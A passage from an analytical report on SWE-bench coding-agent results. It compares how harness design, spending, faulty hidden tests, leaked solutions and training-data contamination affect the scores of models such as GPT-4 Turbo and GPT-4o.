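| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 61.0% | 45.3% | 30.7% | 18.00% |
| CodeR | GPT-4 Turbo | 67.0% | 52.3% | 35.7% | 28.33% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 58.3% | 42.3% | 29.3% | 18.33% |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 73.0% | 52.0% | 36.0% | 24.67% |
| Agentless, October | GPT-4o | 69.7% | 52.0% | 35.3% | 32.00% |
| MentatBot | GPT-4o | 69.3% | 53.3% | 37.3% | 38.00% |

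The share of patches that changed the right file rose from 47.3% with the retrieval baseline to 61.0% with SWE-agent and 69.7% with Agentless. From the baseline to Agentless, that share grew by about half, while the resolve rate rose twelvefold. For every 100 patches that changed the right file, the baseline resolved about 6 issues, SWE-agent about 30 and Agentless about 46.

Most of the gain therefore came after the model had reached the right file, though part of the remaining work was finding the right place within it. From the retrieval baseline to CodeR, the share of patches that changed the right file rose by a factor of 1.4, the share with the right functions by 2.2, and the share with the right lines by 2.8. On a logarithmic scale, used because the factors multiply, better location accounts for 15% of the tenfold rise if measured by files and 44% if measured by lines.

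In the GPT-4o rows, Moatless and Agentless changed the right functions equally often, but Agentless resolved 22 more issues. MentatBot changed the right functions only slightly more often than either, but resolved 40 more issues than Moatless. The harnesses differed mainly in what they did after locating the code, and both Agentless and MentatBot generated tests.

There are several reasons not to lean too hard on these figures:

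- The location data seem to include patches that could not be applied. Only about a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's patches from the retrieval baseline applied on the full set, so much of the gain "after the right file" may be a gain in formatting and not in programming.
- A patch still gets credit if it changes extra files. OpenCSG StarShip, a closed harness that used GPT-4, changed the right file in 90.7% of issues but resolved only 23.67%.
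- Tests can improve the location figures too. If a harness discards patches that fail, it will discard many that changed the wrong place.

The issues where a model finds the right lines are also probably easier than the rest. If a better search helped the model find the right lines in more issues, it would probably fix a smaller share of those.

### Which changes have the best evidence

The strongest evidence is that giving the model a reliable way to edit files raised scores. Removing SWE-agent's `edit` command reduced the number of bugs it fixed from 54 to 31, and later harnesses with very different designs all wrote the patch file so that the model didn't have to. There is weaker evidence that checking the syntax of each edit helped.

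Using tests to choose among patches comes next. In Agentless, reproduction tests raised the number of resolved issues from 81 to 96. Both figures come from the same candidate patches, so luck in writing the patches can't explain the difference, though it can when two harnesses each make a fresh run. The choice of existing tests mattered little. Xia and colleagues note that Agentless would have resolved 98 issues with the benchmark's own list of regression tests, two more than with the tests it selected itself.

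Test-based selection may not work as well elsewhere. It needs a varied set of patches that includes a correct one. In PatchPilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding a reproduction test alone didn't raise the score, but adding the existing tests as well did.

Interaction, in which the model repeatedly runs commands and sees their results, produced a larger jump than either. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 25 more issues with a plain shell than with the retrieval baseline. But the shell let the model search the repository, edit files in place and run code, and any one of these might have helped on its own.

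Agentless is the main reason to doubt that the loop was essential, since even its one-patch version did better than SWE-agent with GPT-4o. A loop was a good way to give a model the right code and a usable editing format, but a fixed series of requests could also do this.

The leaderboards don't settle this argument. Martinez and Franch grouped the entries by harness design and found no statistically significant differences between the groups on Lite. On Verified, the median score was 24.7% for fixed workflows without agents and 54.2% for single agents that chose their own steps. But the first group includes the original retrieval baselines, and the second includes many entries with newer models.

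Of the harness changes, structured search has the weakest evidence that it raised scores. AutoCodeRover's lead over SWE-agent and RepoGraph's lead over the July version of Agentless were both small enough to be due to chance. AutoCodeRover was, however, much cheaper to run than SWE-agent.

### What the extra money and attempts bought

SWE-agent cost 19 times as much per issue as the retrieval baseline, so the extra spending alone may have produced the gain. The table shows each harness's total spending on Lite divided by the number of issues it resolved.

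| Harness | Model | Cost per issue attempted | Total cost per issue resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline | GPT-4 Turbo | $0.13 | $4.90 |
| AutoCodeRover | GPT-4 Turbo | $0.43 | $2.30 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | $2.51 | $13.90 |
| CodeR | GPT-4 Turbo | $3.09 | $10.90 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | $2.53 | $13.80 |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | $0.14 | $0.60 |
| Agentless, July, one patch | GPT-4o | $0.11 | $0.50 |
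| Agentless, October | GPT-4o | $0.70 | $2.20 |

The gains didn't require a higher budget. Moatless and the one-patch version of Agentless cost about as much per issue as the retrieval baseline and resolved about nine times as many issues. GPT-4o's price per token was half as high, which explains only part of the difference.

Published costs may not be comparable. Chen and colleagues report that AutoCodeRover costs $1.30 and uses 112,000 tokens per issue, about three times the figures from its own developers. Chen and colleagues probably used the total for its three runs.

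Part of CodeR's lead over SWE-agent may come from its larger budget, since CodeR could spend up to $8 on an issue and SWE-agent only $4. According to Yang and colleagues, 97 of SWE-agent's 300 runs on Lite reached the limit, and four of those resolved the issue. The model ended the other 203 runs itself and resolved the issue in 50, or about a quarter. If a larger budget had made the 97 runs equally successful, SWE-agent would have resolved 20 more issues, for a total of 74. That estimate is probably too high, since long runs tended to be stuck, and it is still 11 below CodeR's total.

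Extra attempts don't explain CodeR's lead either. Running SWE-agent three times per issue and always picking the correct patch if there was one would have resolved about 82 issues, at $7.53 per issue. CodeR resolved 85 with one submission per issue, without being told which patches were correct. Six runs of SWE-agent would have raised its total to 98, at about $15 per issue. Agentless resolved nearly as many with GPT-4o for $0.70 per issue, even though it had to choose among its patches without the hidden tests.

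Spending mattered more once a harness was already good. Agentless's July version, limited to one patch, resolved 70 issues at a cost of $0.50 each. The full October version resolved 26 more, and each additional issue cost about $6.80.

SIMA, one developer's extension of Moatless, gained the least for its cost in this group. Martinez and Franch say its developer tried 13 arrangements of agents modelled on technology companies, including an "Amazon" built as a tree under one manager and an "Apple" of small competing teams. With GPT-4o, SIMA resolved nine more issues than Moatless, though this gain may not be real. It cost almost six times as much, which works out at about $23 for each additional issue.

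### OpenAI's use of the range

OpenAI's policy for tracking severe risks from its own models, the Preparedness Framework, treats the ability to do software engineering unaided as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. In August 2024, OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4's score on Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval harness to 28.3% with CodeR. It argued that anyone assessing a model's risks has to consider what outside developers might add to it, and that testing should therefore continue "even after training". Outsiders had built these harnesses around a model that was already on sale, so the same argument applies after release.

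This is good evidence of the harness's effect, because the snapshot and the issues stayed the same. The snapshot would have fixed about 3% of these bugs with the retrieval baseline when it was released in November 2023. Seven months later, it fixed 28% with a newer harness. Even at the bottom of the interval, the score rose fivefold.

However, a careful tester could probably have found part of the difference when the snapshot came out, by building a shell-only harness like Yang and colleagues' and measuring about 11%. They had adapted theirs from InterCode, an interactive coding framework that some of them had published in 2023. CodeR's score is 2.6 times that 11%, with an interval of 1.8 to 3.7. OpenAI's range is therefore partly a reason to test more thoroughly before release and partly a reason to test again later.

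The 28.3% also isn't an upper limit on what the model could do, since builders soon moved on to GPT-4o.

The tenfold figure is not a reliable estimate for other abilities or newer models. Much of the gain came from well-formed patches and from tests that a harness could run automatically, and many tasks that matter for safety have no equivalent of either. OpenAI describes SWE-bench as covering only a narrow part of the autonomy risk it wants to track. A newer model that already resolves most of the SWE-bench issues also can't improve tenfold.

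The range doesn't show how often to repeat the tests, but a score can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's own score for GPT-4o on Verified was 33.2% that August. By late October, the new version of Agentless had scored 5.6 points higher.

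## What faulty tests and leaked answers do to the scores

All of these scores depend on hidden tests that sometimes reject correct fixes or accept wrong ones. Some issues also contain their own solution, and a model's training data may include other solutions.

Benchmark errors distort a comparison between harnesses only a little if they affect every harness equally, but more if they favour one. Suppose a third of the issues have tests that no reasonable fix could pass. Two harnesses that fix 15% and 30% of the other issues would then score 10% and 20% overall. The better harness still scores twice as high, although its lead shrinks from 15 points to 10.

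### Tests that reject correct fixes

In one scikit-learn issue, a user noticed that a text-processing class ignores its `copy` setting and asked whether they had missed something. A programmer might reasonably make the setting work or decide that nothing was wrong. But the hidden test passes only if the code warns that the setting is due for removal, in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the pull request. The issue doesn't mention a warning, so no harness could realistically help a model pass.

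OpenAI measured how common such problems were before it released Verified. It had 93 developers review 1,699 randomly chosen issues, with three developers reviewing each one. They rated how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix, each on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings on each question and dropped any issue with a 2 or a 3. It flagged 61.1% of the issues for their tests and 38.3% for their descriptions. It removed 68.3% in total, including issues with other faults. That left about 540 issues, and 500 of them became Verified.

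Using the harshest rating raises these percentages. If each reviewer had flagged the tests of a random 27% of issues, 61% of issues would have had at least one flag. The reviewers presumably agreed more often than they would have by chance, but OpenAI accepts that its filter probably removed too many issues.

GPT-4o's scores in Agentless, 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified, also support this. The model and the harness were the same, so the score doubled because the issues were different, and perhaps because of a little luck. If all the removed issues had been impossible, the score should have tripled, to about 50%. The two scores imply that GPT-4o passed around 8% of the removed issues, assuming Verified is typical of the issues the reviewers accepted.

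### Whether Verified is just easier

Verified also has a smaller share of tasks that the reviewers expected to take over an hour (9%, compared with about 22% of the full set). That difference can't explain much of the doubling. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of the long tasks in either set, having fewer of them would have raised its score only from 16% to about 19%. This estimate doesn't account for a possible shift towards the very shortest tasks.

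OpenAI checked for both effects by comparing scores within each difficulty category, averaged over several harnesses. If a test set just contains more easy issues, its overall score goes up but the score on the easy issues stays the same. OpenAI saw this pattern when it compared the full set with Lite. On Verified, scores within the categories also rose, most clearly for tasks expected to take under an hour.

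The check is good evidence that the full set underestimated what GPT-4o could do, but it doesn't prove that unfair tests caused all of the remaining rise. Issues with clear descriptions may also involve simpler code, in ways that estimates of working time don't capture.

### Patches that pass without fixing the bug

The reviewers mainly looked for tests that were too strict. *UTBoost* describes one that was too lenient, from the plotting library seaborn. The issue was a request to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data, and the hidden test uses data with values missing from both x and y. A patch from an IBM agent removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the hidden test but fails when only x has a missing value.

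The check of AutoCodeRover's patches on Lite found 51 of 78 correct, which suggests that such cases are common. At least two of the researchers compared each patch with the developer's fix and accepted only patches that did the same thing. Zhang, Fan and colleagues report that 25 of the 27 wrong patches changed the same methods as the developer's fix. Some wrong patches used a fix that the issue's author had suggested but the developers hadn't used. Others fixed only the case that the issue mentioned, while the developer also fixed similar cases.

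Those 78 patches come from three runs combined. If the share of correct patches were also 65% in a single run, about 37 of AutoCodeRover's 57 successes would be real fixes, and its score would fall from 19% to about 12%.

*UTBoost* looks for wrong patches with less effort. GPT-4o writes additional tests for an issue, and the system runs them on both the developer's fix and the patches that had passed. If the results differ, two researchers read the code to find out why. The researchers found 23 Lite issues with inadequate tests. They also repaired the part of the grader that reads test results from a printed log, which sometimes read a line of description as the name of a test.

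These changes removed two of AutoCodeRover's 57 successes, or about 4%, while the hand check rejected 35% of its patches. The true share of faulty patches is probably between the two. *UTBoost* can reject a patch only if GPT-4o writes a test that exposes the fault, so its count is a minimum. The hand check may have been too strict, because a patch can meet every request in the issue and still do less than the developer's patch.

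### Issues that contain the answer

The developers of Agentless read all 300 Lite issues and found the exact fix in 13 of them (4.3%). Another 9.7% described every step of the solution in words. But 5.0% suggested a solution that differed from the project's actual fix, which can mislead a model.

A stricter study, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, 2025), counted leaked solutions and weak tests together. This master's thesis, which extends an October 2024 paper, re-examined the patches that SWE-agent produced with GPT-4 Turbo on the full set. The leaderboard lists 286 successes, 251 of which are confirmed in the test logs. Three developers compared each of those 251 patches with the real fix.

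| What the reviewers found | Patches |
|---|---|
| Solution given in the issue or its comments | 57 |
| Hint at the solution in the issue or its comments | 27 |
| Incomplete fix | 33 |
| Incorrect fix | 19 |
| Change to different files or functions | 10 |
| None of these problems | 105 |

When only the last row counts, SWE-agent's score falls from 12.47% to 4.58%. On Lite it falls from 18% to 8%, and on Verified from 22.4% to 10%.

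The 4.58% is too low as an estimate of how many bugs SWE-agent could fix. It counts every patch for a leaked issue as a failure, even a correct one, but keeps those issues in the total of 2,294. Leaving them out of the total as well would give about 7%, if leaks were as common in the whole benchmark as among the solved issues. They may be more common, since Aleithan's own cleaned-up benchmark has only 707 issues. If the 105 patches behind the 4.58% were all for issues in that benchmark, the score would be 15%, higher than the original.

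The study also counts solutions in the comments below an issue as leaks. OpenAI says that models in the standard test receive only the issue's main text, so a solution in a comment couldn't have helped SWE-agent. The thesis doesn't report how many of the 84 leaks were in comments.

The 62 patches that looked wrong are more worrying. Removing only those would lower the score to 8.2%. Such patches make up 25% of the confirmed successes on the full set and 17% on both Lite and Verified. The review behind Verified doesn't seem to have helped, presumably because reviewers checked whether the tests would reject good fixes, not whether they would accept bad ones.

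Aleithan also tested how much the leaks helped. AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o had resolved 64 issues that contained a solution or a hint. After researchers deleted this information from the text, it resolved 39 of them again, or 61%. (The thesis's breakdown by type of leak adds up to only 37.)

Some of AutoCodeRover's failures after the text was deleted would have happened anyway. Two runs of SWE-agent on the same Lite issues had only about two-thirds of their successes in common. If AutoCodeRover varies as much, a second run on the original text would have lost about 21 of the 64 issues, compared with the 25 it lost after the deletions. The deleted text also included descriptions of the expected behaviour, which a programmer would need. Without a second run on the original text, the experiment can't show that the leaks mattered much.

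### How a harness could make memory more useful

Contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or solutions in a model's training data, is harder to detect than a solution leaked in the issue text. But what a frozen model has memorized stays the same in every harness. If GPT-4 Turbo had known a fix well enough to write it out on seeing the issue, it would have resolved that issue with both the retrieval baseline and CodeR. Memorization alone therefore can't explain why the same snapshot resolved 8 issues with the baseline and 85 with CodeR.

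But a better harness might let a model use more of what it remembers. A model might remember which file the developers changed but not the code they wrote. With SWE-agent it could open that file, but in the retrieval baseline the memory would be useless if BM25 had left the file out. Remembering a fix also doesn't help if the model can't write it as a valid patch. And a model that recalls a fix only once in 20 attempts will probably produce it at least once among Agentless's 40 candidates, and a test could then pick it out.

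Newer models do seem to remember where code is in the SWE-bench projects. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models the text of an issue and the project's name, without any code, and asked which file needed changing. The best model was right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, compared with at most 53% for projects outside SWE-bench. Some of this may be general knowledge of a project's layout, which an experienced Django developer would also have.

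Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested whether this familiarity affects complete runs. They reworded the issues and disguised the repositories without changing what the programs do. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, for example, and functions might appear in a different order. The scores of four recent models on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming lowered them the most. Runs also took more steps, and over 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the repository. On issues newer than the models, the disguise made runs more expensive but didn't lower the scores, so the loss on Verified probably came from removing familiar names rather than from making the code harder to understand.

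Memory therefore seems to help most with searching, which SWE-agent and CodeR added, among other things. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's gain could have come from memory, but probably not most of it, because most of the rise on Lite came after the model had reached the right file. No similar experiment with GPT-4 Turbo seems to exist.

### GPT-4 on newer issues

GPT-4 Turbo's training data ends in April 2023, and about 94% of SWE-bench's issues and fixes are older than that, so the model could have seen them during training.

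The benchmark's makers compared issues from before 2023 with later ones, in their experiment that gave models the right files. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 resolved 1.96% of the older issues and none of the newer ones. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4 had memorized older fixes, because the sample had only about 64 newer issues. Even with an unchanged success rate, GPT-4 would have failed on all of them more than a quarter of the time. Claude 2 did slightly worse on the newer issues (4.23%, down from 4.87%), and ChatGPT-3.5 did slightly better.

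Aleithan collected 548 issues from after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ends, and removed those with leaked solutions. Developers then checked the passing patches by hand. The retrieval baseline with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 0.73% of the issues, and SWE-agent with the same model snapshot resolved 1.99%. AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o resolved 3.83%, compared with 18.83% on the original benchmark.

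The thesis attributes the fall to the models' earlier exposure to the answers, but the two scores use different standards. The 18.83% includes every patch that passed the tests, while the hand check of the new issues rejected an average of 68% of the passing patches. Counting those rejected patches would put AutoCodeRover at around 12% on the new issues. The new set also has no issues from Django, which supplied more than half of SWE-agent's successes on Lite. Earlier exposure may account for some of the remaining difference, but this experiment cannot show how much.

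SWE-agent still resolved almost three times as many of the new issues as the baseline, about 11 compared with 4. Because these numbers are so small, the 95% interval for this ratio is wide, from 0.9 to 8.6. The harness may have helped less on these issues than on the original ones, where it multiplied the score by 9.5, but there are too few results to estimate how much less.

### OpenAI's audit in 2026

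In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 issues that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 issues, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. The tests for one pylint issue import a function called `get_annotation`, which doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch without that function fails immediately. The original selection process should have removed such cases. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't requested in the issue. For instance, one sympy pull request fixed three bugs and its tests cover all three, but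 the model receives the report of only one.

OpenAI chose issues that a strong model found difficult, and faulty tests are one reason models fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to Verified as a whole. The 82 issues are 16% of Verified, a share better treated as a minimum. If GPT-4o had solved none of them in 2024, removing them would raise its score from 38.8% to 46% in Agentless and from 23.2% to 28% in SWE-agent. Agentless's score would still be 1.7 times SWE-agent's.

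OpenAI looked for memorised answers by having GPT-5 question three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of real fixes. Gemini wrote out the text of one issue and its patch when given only the issue's identification number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled a parameter from Django's release notes. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the issue didn't clearly ask for it. Memorised details can therefore help a model pass an unfair test that a good programmer would fail.

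OpenAI's findings are strong evidence against trusting recent scores on Verified, but weak evidence about scores from 2024. OpenAI didn't test GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o for leaked answers. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ends six months before SWE-bench came out in October 2023, so the model can't have been trained on the benchmark itself, although it may have seen the original pull requests. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 also resolved only 3.4% of issues when the prompt included almost exactly the lines to change. If it had memorized many of the fixes, it should have done better, even though it had trouble writing valid patches.

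### Which comparisons hold up

Two corrections cover enough harnesses to test the comparisons on Lite. One is the regrading in *UTBoost*. For the other, the Agentless developers removed 51 issues that contained the exact fix, suggested a misleading one or lacked necessary information.

| Harness | Model | Original, 300 issues | Regraded, 300 issues | Flawed issues removed, 249 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
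| Retrieval baseline | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 (2.67%) | 7 (2.33%) | 5 (2.01%) |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 54 (18.00%) | 52 (17.33%) | 42 (16.87%) |
| CodeR | GPT-4 Turbo | 85 (28.33%) | 80 (26.67%) | 71 (28.51%) |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 55 (18.33%) | 51 (17.00%) | 45 (18.07%) |
| Agentless, October | GPT-4o | 96 (32.00%) | 91 (30.33%) | 84 (33.73%) |

Neither regrading nor removing the flawed issues meaningfully reduces the gains. CodeR's score rises from 10.6 times the baseline to 11.4 times with regrading and 14 times without the flawed issues, though the baseline count is now so low that the exact multiple means even less than before. With GPT-4o, Agentless's score stays between 1.7 and 1.9 times SWE-agent's.

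The rise from the baseline is also large under much harsher assumptions. If only 65% of CodeR's patches were correct, the share found in a hand check of AutoCodeRover's patches, and all eight of the baseline's were correct, CodeR would still have fixed seven times as many bugs as the baseline. On the full set, 105 SWE-agent patches passed Aleithan's review, 3.5 times the 30 baseline patches that passed the ordinary tests.

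CodeR's lead over SWE-agent is less secure. It holds up if the two harnesses produce wrong-but-passing patches about equally often, as the regrading suggests. But Aleithan's reviewers thought nine of SWE-agent's 54 Lite patches were wrong, which leaves 45. If 35% of CodeR's patches were wrong, it would have 55 or 56 left. Its lead would then be about ten issues, which could be partly luck.

Regrading reverses or shrinks some small leads. In the original scores on Lite, SWE-agent resolved one more issue with GPT-4o than with GPT-4 Turbo, but after regrading it resolved one fewer. Agentless's lead over AutoCodeRover-v2 shrinks from four issues to one.
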